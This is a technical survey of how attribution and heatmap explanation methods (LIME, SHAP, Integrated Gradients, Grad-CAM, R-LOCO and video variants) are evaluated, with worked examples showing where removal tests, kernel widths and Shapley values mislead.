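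On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, AHA's deletion score averaged 0.138 across black, grey and blurred replacements, compared with 0.286 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for TIS, a slower method that runs the transformer on many subsets of patches. Three further training steps on each test picture reduced AHA's score to about 0.12.

These scores are weaker evidence for AHA than they would be for a method that had not trained on them. Painting over certain pixels may lower a classifier's confidence by exposing a weakness in the network, and optimising for the score can select such pixels. Schinagl and colleagues say that training on individual pixels would risk this, so they rank larger squares, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. The precautions are sensible, but the need for them shows that a map can score well without being a good explanation.

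A comparison is fairer when it uses a test that the method did not train on. The researchers scored several methods on the same 5,000 pictures and classifier, once with deletion and insertion and once with ROAD. The table shows the classifier's output with the most important parts kept minus its output with them removed, so higher is better. MDA is an earlier method that optimises deletion and insertion separately for every picture.

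| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD difference |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |

MDA beats TIS on the scores that it optimises but loses to it on ROAD. AHA stays ahead on ROAD, but its lead over TIS falls from 0.151 to 0.012. The scales are not identical, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the lead came from training on the test, but it suggests that much of it did. ROAD also works by removing evidence and measuring the output, so it would not reveal a weakness shared by all such tests.

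One defence of AHA avoids the charge of circularity. The order in which black squares reduce a classifier's confidence fastest is a property of that classifier, so someone who wants to know that order should optimise for it. This fits the view that an attribution is good or bad only for a stated question, but the user then has to read the map as an answer to that question. Schinagl and colleagues themselves call deletion and insertion proxy measures that are sensitive to what replaces the removed input.

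In one of their experiments, they planted the evidence by adding a small white circle to every picture of sunglasses in ImageNet. They then continued training a classifier on the altered dataset until it recognised all the sunglasses pictures with circles. AHA, which had been trained on the original classifier, first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. The circle stood out only after up to five steps of further training on the new classifier. The refined maps are encouraging, though the evidence consists of examples. The initial maps show a risk of training explainers in advance. If the classifier later changes, the explainer can still draw a neat map of what the earlier version would have used.

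### Changing features inside the network

Removal tests can also change features inside the model instead of the input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it processed sentences from film reviews. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, in this case 32,768. About 87 percent of the values are zero, so setting a feature to zero is much less unusual for the model than a black square is for an image classifier.

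They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review was positive. One was linear and the other was a neural network. They used SHAP to calculate each feature's Shapley values for the probe, then increased the feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

The size of a SHAP score should predict how much the feature matters, and its sign should predict the direction of the feature's effect. Across 116 features, the rank correlation for size was 0.256 with the linear probe and 0.279 with the neural probe. Both correlations are weak but remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For direction, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero.

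The result for direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks, because the researchers had averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j) ,$$

where $w_j$ is its weight in the probe, $\bar x_j$ is its average activity in those sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average activity in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between their averages is mostly chance. Suppose the weight is 2 and the average activity is 0.28. A background average of 0.30 gives a score of −0.04, and a background average of 0.25 gives +0.06, although the feature pushes the probe towards "positive" in both cases. The probe's weights, whose signs do not depend on this accident, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effect.

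Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. When Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero in 100 sentences, the single-sentence scores had average correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 with the direction of the effect for the two probes, while the averaged scores had negative correlations. The averaged scores correlated better with the size of the effect for the neural probe, at 0.37 against 0.08. A method can therefore be more faithful about the size of a feature's effect but less faithful about its direction. Deletion scores would not show this difference, since they use only the order of the features.

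The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP values separated the changed features from the others with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52. Attributions cover only the features present in the text, so they are a poor guide to deletions.

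On the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is not good evidence that they are right. But SHAP explained the probe, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. If the probe relied on features that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe would have failed this test.

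### Agreement with radiologists is a different test

In medicine, researchers often compare heatmaps with regions that doctors have marked, which is a test of plausibility.

A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad took heatmaps from four models that read chest X-rays and compared them with regions that radiologists had marked. The New Indian Express reports that the conference MICCAI 2026 has accepted the study. MAIRA-2 ranked above MedGemma on overlap with the marked regions, but two radiologists who looked at the heatmaps rated MedGemma higher.

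The researchers suggest that a radiologist wants to see the area around an abnormality as well as the abnormality itself. Suppose a lesion covers 4 squares of a grid. A tight map marks 3 of them and 1 other square, so the map and the lesion share 3 of the 5 squares they cover together, an overlap of 0.6. A broad map marks all 4 and 8 others, so its overlap is 4 out of 12, or 0.33. The tight map has the higher overlap, but a doctor who needs to judge how far the disease extends may prefer the broad one.

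A model may achieve high overlap without locating the disease in the picture. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the heatmaps did no better on typical cases than simple templates of where each disease usually appears. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma clearly responded to the individual X-ray only on unusual cases. The radiologists' part of the study covered 124 cases, according to the same report.

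The overlap and the radiologists' ratings don't measure faithfulness. Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the maps became less accurate when the team removed diagnostic information, so the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Such a map could mark the disease correctly without showing what led to the diagnosis.

Low overlap between a heatmap and the area a radiologist marked is just as ambiguous. *XBench* (2025), a benchmark for chest X-ray models, cites earlier findings that saliency methods often miss small abnormalities that radiologists mark. In these cases, the method may have failed to show what the model used, or the model may have used something else. This matters because hospital teams increasingly inspect heatmaps before they adopt a system. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) describe this trend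 in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* and point out that a plausible heatmap can accompany a wrong prediction.

The radiologists' marks are more useful as a guide to what to remove. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares hiding the marked region with hiding a corner of the X-ray. The model is probably reacting to the mask if both change the answer equally often, and it may not be using the marked region if neither does. In one set of 80 cases, a text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8 percent correctly without the X-ray, compared with 81.3 percent for a human reader.

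## What an explanation without sampling noise still gets wrong

A LIME explanation may do badly on a removal test because of an unlucky sample of altered copies. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, as the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the picture and LIME's settings. If those values are misleading, sampling more copies won't correct them.

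Their theorem also gives a number of copies that is certain to be enough, but it is far too large to be useful because it contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, about $6\times10^{27}$ at the default kernel width. A similar bound from Tan and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of regions. LIME came close to its limit with far fewer copies on simple test classifiers for pictures of digits, where five runs with 1,000 copies each nearly matched the predicted values.

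### What LIME settles on

The limit is easiest to read for a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, $\sum_u \lambda_u x_u$. The weights $\lambda_u$ are also the gradient. For superpixel $J_j$, LIME settles on

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u) ,$$

where $\xi_u$ is the pixel's original value and $\bar\xi_u$ is its replacement. The coefficient equals the fall in the output when LIME removes the superpixel, whatever the kernel width.

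By default, LIME removes a superpixel by replacing its pixels with their mean, which can hide important evidence. Suppose a superpixel has four pixels with values 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and the classifier gives each a weight of 1. Together they add 2 to the output. Replacing all four with their mean, 0.5, leaves the sum at 2, so the superpixel's score is zero. If LIME replaced them with black instead, the score would be 2. A high-contrast patch can therefore get a score of zero if the classifier responds only to its average brightness.

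For smooth nonlinear classifiers, Garreau and Mardaoui approximate LIME's coefficients by summing Integrated Gradients scores over each superpixel, with the replacement image as the baseline. The Jaccard overlap between the top five superpixels from this sum and LIME's top five was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for one with 12 layers, and 0.35 for Inception V3, where chance would give about 0.05. LIME used its default 1,000 copies, so sampling noise probably caused some of the disagreement. The approximation fails for a random forest, whose output changes only in jumps. Its gradient and Integrated Gradients scores are zero almost everywhere, while LIME can still detect the jumps.

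### A kernel width that switches a feature off

For tables of numbers, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default four, each holding a quarter of the training data. It records only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original, so each coefficient describes the effect of being inside the original's bin rather than outside it.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the limit for a linear model. They assumed that the copies come from a normal distribution and that LIME weights them by their actual distance from the original. Their formula amounts to

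$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}) ,$$

where $a_j$ is the model's slope for feature $j$, and $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the weighted averages of the feature over copies inside and outside the bin. A feature that the model ignores gets zero, as it should. But a feature that the model uses also gets zero if the two averages happen to be equal.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the original value is 0.5, and its bin runs from 0 to 0.67. If the model's slope is 10, the formula gives these coefficients:

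| Kernel width | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 |

With a wide kernel, most of the weight outside the bin belongs to copies with lower values, so being inside the bin seems to raise the output. A narrow kernel gives more weight to copies close to 0.5, which is nearer the bin's upper edge than its lower one. Among the copies outside the bin, those just above it then count most, so being inside the bin seems to lower the output. At a width of 0.69, the effects of the copies above and below the bin cancel.

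Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on the model $10x_1-10x_2$ with eight unused features. At a width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's two slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first remained. They also found that the surrogate's output generally differs from the model's, even at the input it is meant to explain.

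LIME's standard code is less exposed to this failure because it measures distance by which features have left their bins. Every perturbed copy that leaves a feature's bin has its weight reduced by the same factor, so for a linear model the coefficients depend on the choice of bins but not on the kernel width. If a user picks three bins and the data are symmetric, the model's average output is the same across the low and high bins combined as in the middle bin. Any feature in its middle bin then scores zero, however steep the model's slope for that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg's later *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses the standard version and confirms that LIME ignores unused features when the model is linear, but finds misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do.

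### Two regions that both matter and score zero

An explanation can miss evidence when features interact, even without bins or awkward replacement colours. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if two regions of a picture are both present or both absent, and 0 if only one is present. Both are present in the original picture, so removing either one alone changes the decision.

If all four masked copies count equally, A's coefficient is the mean output with A kept minus the mean output with A removed, which is (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0. B's is also 0. The surrogate therefore returns 0.5 for every copy, and LIME's explanation gives neither region any importance. This result does not come from sampling noise, because LIME used every possible mask.

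Now suppose each removed region halves a copy's weight, so the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. With A kept, the weighted mean output is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. With A removed, it is 0.25/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1/3. The difference is 1/3, so A's coefficient becomes 1/3, and by symmetry so does B's. In general, if each removal multiplies the weight by $w$, both coefficients are $(1-w)/(1+w)$.

| Weight factor per removed region | Each coefficient | $R^2$ | Surrogate's output with both removed (true value 1) |
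|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.65 |

Every row is exactly repeatable, and which one the user sees depends on the kernel. A careful user would at least take an $R^2$ of 0 or 0.2 as a warning, as Ribeiro and colleagues intended. OptiLIME, which searches for a kernel width with an acceptable fit, would favour a narrow kernel here, and the coefficients would then correctly show that removing one region lowers the output. But the same surrogate predicts −0.65 when both regions are missing, so its good fit hides that the classifier is comparing them.

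Shapley values don't help. Adding feature A first lowers the output by 1, and adding it second raises the output by 1, so its Shapley value, the average of the two effects, is 0.

### Why exact methods disagree

Han and colleagues treat eight attribution methods as approximations to the classifier. They trace such differences to how a method alters the input and whether its linear model has to match the classifier's outputs or its slopes. The table includes C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise to the input instead of removing parts of it; Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value; and occlusion, which measures the effect of each part separately.

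| Method | How the input changes | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | noise that shrinks to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | random noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | random noise | outputs |
| Gradient × Input | scaling by a factor close to 1 | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | scaling by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| LIME | random removal, with weights that favour close copies | outputs |
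| Kernel SHAP | random removal, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | masks that single out one part | outputs |

SmoothGrad fits the scheme because it returns the mean gradient over noisy copies of the input, and the mean of a set of slopes is the single slope with the smallest average squared distance from them. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not fit the scheme.

Explanation methods can give different answers even when each is computed exactly. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$, the gradient and SmoothGrad give 6, the slope at that point. Integrated Gradients and occlusion, with a baseline of 0, give 9, the total rise in the output from 0 to 3. Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the input and gives 18, which is how much the output would rise from 0 to 3 if the slope were 6 throughout.

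None of these numbers contains an error, because each answers a different question about the same curve.

Methods can rank features differently even for a linear model. For $3x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 10), the gradient gives scores of 3 and 1, ranking $x_1$ first. Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion with a zero baseline give 3 and 10, ranking $x_2$ first. The gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in each feature, while the others measure how much each feature contributes to the output of 13.

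Han and colleagues claim that no explanation is best for every neighbourhood, and the proof is simple. If no linear model can match the classifier everywhere, any linear explanation must have a large error at some input, and that error will show up in a neighbourhood that contains the input. For example, every straight line misses $x^2$ by at least 4.5 somewhere between 0 and 6. The tangent at 3 is very accurate near 3 but misses by 9 at 0 and 6.

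They tested this on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A removal test therefore favours methods that rely on removal, which is another reason not to treat deletion scores as a neutral measure of faithfulness.

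For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return a linear model's own weights, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad. These methods suit someone who wants to know the weights, but not someone who asks which feature contributed most to the 13, so the recommendation also assumes a particular question.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds a similar disagreement between explanations of a text classifier that uses attention. The paper derives the explanation LIME approaches as its number of samples grows, and shows that this limit differs considerably from the gradient explanation. Runs of LIME with default settings closely matched the limit, so sampling noise can't account for the difference.

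### When an attribution is no better than a guess

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues goes further than Han and colleagues' result, because it shows that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can fail in the very neighbourhood the user asks about. It concerns one feature of one input and two rival accounts of how the output behaves near the feature's current value, for instance that it rises or that it falls. It has three conditions:

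- The attribution method is complete and linear.
- The feature can vary continuously, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the interval of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

The proof builds models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. Take a single feature with the value 1, a baseline of 0, and three models that each run in a straight line from 0 to 0.8 and then behave as follows:

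| Output near the input | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | At the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Falling | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Completeness requires each score to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. If the models also output 1 at the baseline, all three scores become 0 while the behaviour near the input stays the same. The construction extends to many features if the model's output doesn't depend on the others, because linearity then gives this feature the score it would have alone.

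A user who sees only the score has to treat the rising and falling models alike. If the user answers "rising" with probability $t$, the answer is right with probability $t$ for the rising model and $1-t$ for the falling one. The theorem states this as

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 ,$$

where each term is the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model of its kind. A coin flip reaches 1, and so does always giving the same answer. "No better than guessing" therefore refers to what the score can guarantee across all models in the class. It doesn't mean that half of all conclusions from Shapley values are wrong.

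Bilodeau and colleagues also looked for the problem in ordinary cases. For a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained 10 networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method did about as well as guessing on the three image datasets.

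The image result is less decisive for heatmaps because the researchers tested ten individual pixels per picture, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region. The theorem also doesn't rule out using feature scores to answer other questions. In the three-model example, a score of 1 correctly gives the effect of moving the feature from the baseline to its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient reliably separates models that react from models that don't.

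### Asking the model directly

Their advice to define the task and query the model comes with a guarantee. Suppose the user wants to know whether any change to a feature within a range of length $\delta$ alters the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. If the output does change by $\varepsilon$ somewhere, it cannot return to its old value immediately, so it stays altered over a stretch of about $2\varepsilon/L$. A random query lands there with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and $n$ queries detect the change with probability

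$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

The test never flags a model that doesn't react. With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries detect over 92 percent of the models that react. For ten features that vary separately, the probability per query falls to $0.4^{10}$, about 0.0001, which is why Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries for their ten-pixel watermark. Changing the whole watermark together would take far fewer queries, but could miss a model that reacts only to particular combinations of pixels.

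The guarantee depends on the limit on how fast the output changes. The same limit does not protect Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, because the proof against them can use models that obey it. For the matching classifier, direct queries are much simpler. Three calls, one with A removed, one with B removed and one with both removed, show everything missing from the coefficients.

### Copies unlike the data

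Even with unlimited copies, an explanation can also be wrong because the classifier behaves strangely on all of them. Suppose a classifier's output drops from 0.9 to 0.6 whenever a picture contains a grey patch anywhere. With two regions and equal weights, LIME gives each region a score of 0.15 even if neither contains any evidence for the class, because the scores measure the classifier's reaction to grey patches.

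Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested how far the altered copies LIME makes of an input depart from real data. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they compared the copies with similar training posts, using a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. With samples of 20, the test found a difference for every post. With samples of 100, the classifier's outputs on the two sets also differed for all but one post. The results for 188 ImageNet pictures were similar, and the surrogates fitted the classifier poorly.

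The image comparison exaggerates the problem because it compared altered copies of one picture with random pictures of the same class. Even unaltered copies of a single wolf photograph would differ from a varied collection of wolves. The test also doesn't show how much the difference changed the explanations. It does establish that LIME runs the classifier on inputs unlike its training data. Garreau and Mardaoui list vulnerability to deliberate manipulation among LIME's known weaknesses.

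### A model that changes its rule

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, propose a method that uses only real data points. They begin with a model that follows different rules in different parts of the input space:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

All features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. For an input with $x_6=-0.5$, small changes to $x_3$ and $x_4$ have no effect, but their Shapley values are generally not zero because the calculation includes cases where $x_6$ is unknown and the other rule might apply. In half of the orders in which features can be revealed, $x_3$ comes before $x_6$ and counts for half its value, since the second rule applies half the time. Its Shapley value is therefore $x_3/4$, while that of $x_1$ is $3x_1/4$. If $x_1$ is 0.2 and $x_3$ is 0.8, the scores are 0.15 and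 0.20, so the feature that the active rule does not use ranks higher.

Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a failure of local explanation. A defender could reply that $x_3$ deserves some credit because it would have mattered if $x_6$ had been positive. But then the explanation is about how the prediction compares with an average over other inputs, rather than which features the active rule uses.

Their repair, R-LOCO, works in four steps:

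1. It trains one predictor with all the features and, for each feature, another predictor without it.
2. For every data point, it records how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. It clusters points with similar lists of losses.
4. It averages the losses within each cluster and gives every member these averages as its explanation.

If every point in a cluster follows the same rule, the other rules cannot affect the cluster's scores. R-LOCO also avoids the cancellation in the matching classifier. If the four combinations of regions are equally common, leaving out either region makes 0.5 the best prediction, which adds a squared error of 0.25. Squared errors can't cancel, so both regions get credit.

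Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on this model and two harder ones, one with squares and square roots and the other with products of features. They excluded the features that select the rule, then counted how many of the active rule's features ranked at the top. LOCO is the same method without clusters.

| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
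| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the correct clusters | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The table gives 41 percent for Shapley values, but with the fractions 3/4 and 1/4 derived above, exact values would put about 80 percent of the relevant features in the top two. Estimation error or some detail of the scoring probably explains much of the gap. The example with 0.15 and 0.20 still proves that exact Shapley values can misrank features, but they do so less often than the table suggests.

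R-LOCO depends on finding the right clusters. Amoukou and Brunel describe a model for which it can't, one that outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ if $x_1$ is negative. Leaving out either feature adds the same squared error, $x_2^2$, under both rules, so the lists of losses are identical and the clusters mix the rules. Adding the signed errors to the lists separates the two rules.

On two real datasets, the researchers set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much a boosted-tree model's predictions worsened. R-LOCO did better than every alternative on the diabetes data. On the California housing data, it was best for the top three features, and another regional method was slightly better after that. The test measures how much accuracy falls when features are removed, which is also what R-LOCO measures, so it favours R-LOCO in the way that Han and colleagues describe.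 R-LOCO also trains new predictors without each feature. If two features carry the same information, a new predictor can use the one that remains, so both may score near zero even though the original model relies on one of them.

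## Applying image explanations to video

Suppose a video shows a hand on top of a cup, pushing it from left to right across a table. Playing the frames in reverse gives a second clip, in which the cup moves from right to left. A good video classifier should label the first clip "pushing left to right" and the second "pushing right to left".

A method that explains each frame as a separate photograph uses only that frame, so a given frame gets the same heatmap in both clips. The maps may well mark the hand and the cup, but they can't explain why the labels differ. Actions like these are common in some datasets. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) point out in *READ*, a study of video attribution, that the 174 classes of Something-Something V2 depend on how someone handles an object, not on what it is. A single frame therefore usually doesn't reveal the class.

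### When frame-by-frame maps are enough

Some classifiers treat a video as a pile of photographs. They score each frame $I_t$ separately and average the results over the $T$ frames:

$$f(\text{video}) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(I_t) .$$

Each frame adds $g(I_t)/T$ to the output regardless of the other frames, so faithful maps of the individual frames together explain the whole decision. Averaging can work well for recognizing that someone is playing tennis, because almost any frame shows a racket and a court. But the average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the classifier gives the two cup clips identical outputs and must get at least one of them wrong.

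*Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019) describes early video networks that pooled frame features in this way and lost the temporal information. Later networks keep it in different ways. Recurrent networks carry a memory from each frame to the next, and 3D convolutional networks use filters that cover several frames at once. Other systems add a second network for optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between frames.

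For these networks, even an exact explanation of the whole clip may not show that the order mattered. For example, a toy classifier might use only the cup's position in three frames, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, with −1 for left, 0 for the middle and 1 for right. Its score is $p_3-p_1$ for "left to right" and $p_1-p_3$ for "right to left", so each clip scores 2 for its correct class. If the baseline has the cup in the middle throughout, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the three frames scores of 1, 0 and 1 for either clip. The frames with the cup on the left and on the right therefore each score 1, whichever comes first. These scores correctly identify the frames that matter, but they don't show a user that swapping those frames would change the answer.

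*Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) argues that people view the explanation of a 3D network as a series of images, so they can't tell whether a region matters for its shape and colour or for its motion. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) makes the same criticism of frame-by-frame Grad-CAM, with the example of a kitchen robot that must recognise someone putting down a plate. A highlighted plate could mean that the network followed the movement, or that it recognised the plate and inferred the action from the context.

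### Heatmaps over a block of space and time

The simplest way to extend Grad-CAM and similar methods is to treat the video as a block with time as a third dimension. Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Tubes*, do this for 3D networks. In such a network, the activation maps $a_j$ of the last convolutional layer extend over time as well as space. The method multiplies each map by the weight $y_j$ that the class gives it, ignores maps whose weight is below a threshold $\tau$, and adds up the rest:

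$$\text{tube}(t,u,v) = \sum_{j:\ y_j\ge\tau} y_j\,a_j(t,u,v) .$$

It then interpolates the result up to the size of the video. In a tai chi clip, the tube was strong during a backward step and a movement of the left hand, but not during the forward step between them.

Stergiou and colleagues also compared a 3D network with one that processes frames separately, using a clip of someone stirring. The frame-based network's map marked something in every frame, while the 3D network's map marked regions only in frames with movement. They took this as evidence that 3D convolutions use motion. The evidence is weak because the frames with movement may also show the utensil most clearly. A 3D network can also still rely mostly on static context, as *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) found for its own network.

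Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no new formula for video because it works for inputs of any shape. In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) applied a version of it to a 3D network that takes 16 frames at a time, using 1,000 sports videos. They added up the relevance scores within each frame and calculated each frame's share of the total.

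The first and last frames received the largest shares. Anders and colleagues fitted a curve that gives roughly 9 or 10 percent at either end and 4 percent in the middle. Equal shares would be about 6 percent. An untrained copy of the network had the opposite pattern, because the middle frames have more connections to the output. Training must therefore have produced the larger shares at the ends.

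Their explanation is that the border frames partly make up for what lies outside the short clip. When they gave the network a single frame repeated 16 times, the border effect was strong, even though every frame contained the same evidence. The effect weakened as they spaced the frames further apart. A high score for the first frame therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything special happens in it. Taking every second frame also raised accuracy from 60 to about 61 percent without retraining.

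Trędowicz and colleagues found a stronger effect of position in VideoMamba, a network that scans the patches of a video in sequence and keeps a running memory. One of its scans runs backwards, so it reaches the first frame last, just before the network passes the memory to the classifier. On 300 clips from the Kinetics-400 dataset, the first frame had the highest score in 86.7 percent of the maps from Layer-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. The figure was 67.0 percent for MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for such networks, and 28.0 percent for READ, the researchers' own method, which traces each patch's contribution to the final memory.

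They treat the older methods' preference for the first frame as a bias, but a faithful map should show that preference if the network really depends more on that frame. When they removed and restored whole frames on Kinetics-400, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.144 for READ, 0.139 for MambaLRP and 0.049 for Layer-CAM. MambaLRP's strong preference for the first frame therefore did little to lower its score on this test. On Something-Something V2, where motion matters most, MambaLRP beat READ by 0.184 to 0.154.

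### Hiding pieces of a video

To explain a video, LIME needs regions that extend over time. SLIC, a common segmentation algorithm, clusters pixels by colour and position, and for video also by time. The resulting 3D superpixels are patches of similar colour that extend across frames. A regular grid of boxes is simpler, but a moving object soon leaves its box, so masking the box hides different things in different frames.

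Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, make the hidden patches follow the motion instead. Their method, AOSA, has four steps:

1. It places a grid of points on the first frame and centres a small square patch on each.
2. It uses optical flow to move each point from frame to frame, and stops if the point leaves the picture.
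3. It combines each patch's track with the three tracks that move most similarly, so that more of a moving object disappears at once.
4. It runs the classifier with the combined track hidden, and gives the hidden area a high score if the output is low.

On the UCF101 dataset with the 3D network R3D, AOSA's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.489, compared with 0.424 for fixed boxes and 0.426 for Grad-CAM. However, a track normally runs through the whole clip, so its score doesn't show which part mattered. An object that enters later has no track of its own.

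Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, break such methods down into separate choices and adapt six of them to video.

The first choice is how to divide the video. Four of the methods use about 200 SLIC regions. Video RISE divides the video into four slices of time and each slice into a 7 × 7 grid, for a total of 196 boxes. In a 16-frame clip, each slice covers four frames, so a push that takes less than four frames may fall entirely within one slice.

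The video methods also differ in how many regions they hide at once. Video LIME and Video RISE hide about half, while Video Kernel SHAP mixes masks of different sizes. Video LOCO hides one region at a time and, unlike the original LOCO, doesn't retrain the model. Video SOS slides one box through 1,183 positions. Hiding one region can miss important evidence in video because neighbouring frames repeat much of the same content. Video UP, named after univariate predictors, hides everything except one region, which may leave too little for the classifier to recognise anything.

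The number of altered copies depends on the previous two choices. The researchers used 1,000 copies (five per region) for the methods that hide random sets of regions, and about 200 for Video LOCO and Video UP.

The missing regions were replaced with a blurred version of the video, because when they were black, the networks failed to recognise the class whichever region was missing. The edges of the blurred regions were also softened, since sharp edges could look like new shapes.

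### How the six methods compared

Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested the methods on three networks, using 30 correctly classified videos from each of three datasets. Besides deletion and insertion, they measured the average drop, which is the percentage fall in confidence after blurring lower-scoring parts of the video more strongly. On one dataset with boxes drawn around the people, they also measured how often the highest-scoring point fell inside the box and how much the highlighted area overlapped the box. The table averages the published results over the three networks.

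| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Highest point in box | Overlap with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | 0.17 | 0.78 | 21% | 30% | 17% |
| Video Kernel SHAP | 0.22 | 0.72 | 28% | 28% | 16% |
| Video RISE | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3% | 36% | 16% |
| Video SOS | 0.34 | 0.60 | 35% | 40% | 12% |
| Video LOCO | 0.29 | 0.67 | 70% | 36% | 17% |
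| Video UP | 0.45 | 0.53 | 72% | 26% | 16% |

Video LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on all three networks, which made it a sensible baseline in 2024. Saliency Tubes came close on one network, with a deletion score of 0.17 and an insertion score of 0.71 against Video LIME's 0.15 and 0.76, and took only seconds. However, Saliency Tubes can't explain one of the three networks, a transformer.

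The tests used the same kind of blur as the six methods, which may have given those methods an advantage over ones that replace parts of the video differently. AOSA, which had the best combined scores on UCF101 in its own paper, had an average deletion score of 0.40 in these tests. The networks also differed, so the blur may not fully explain the difference in AOSA's results.

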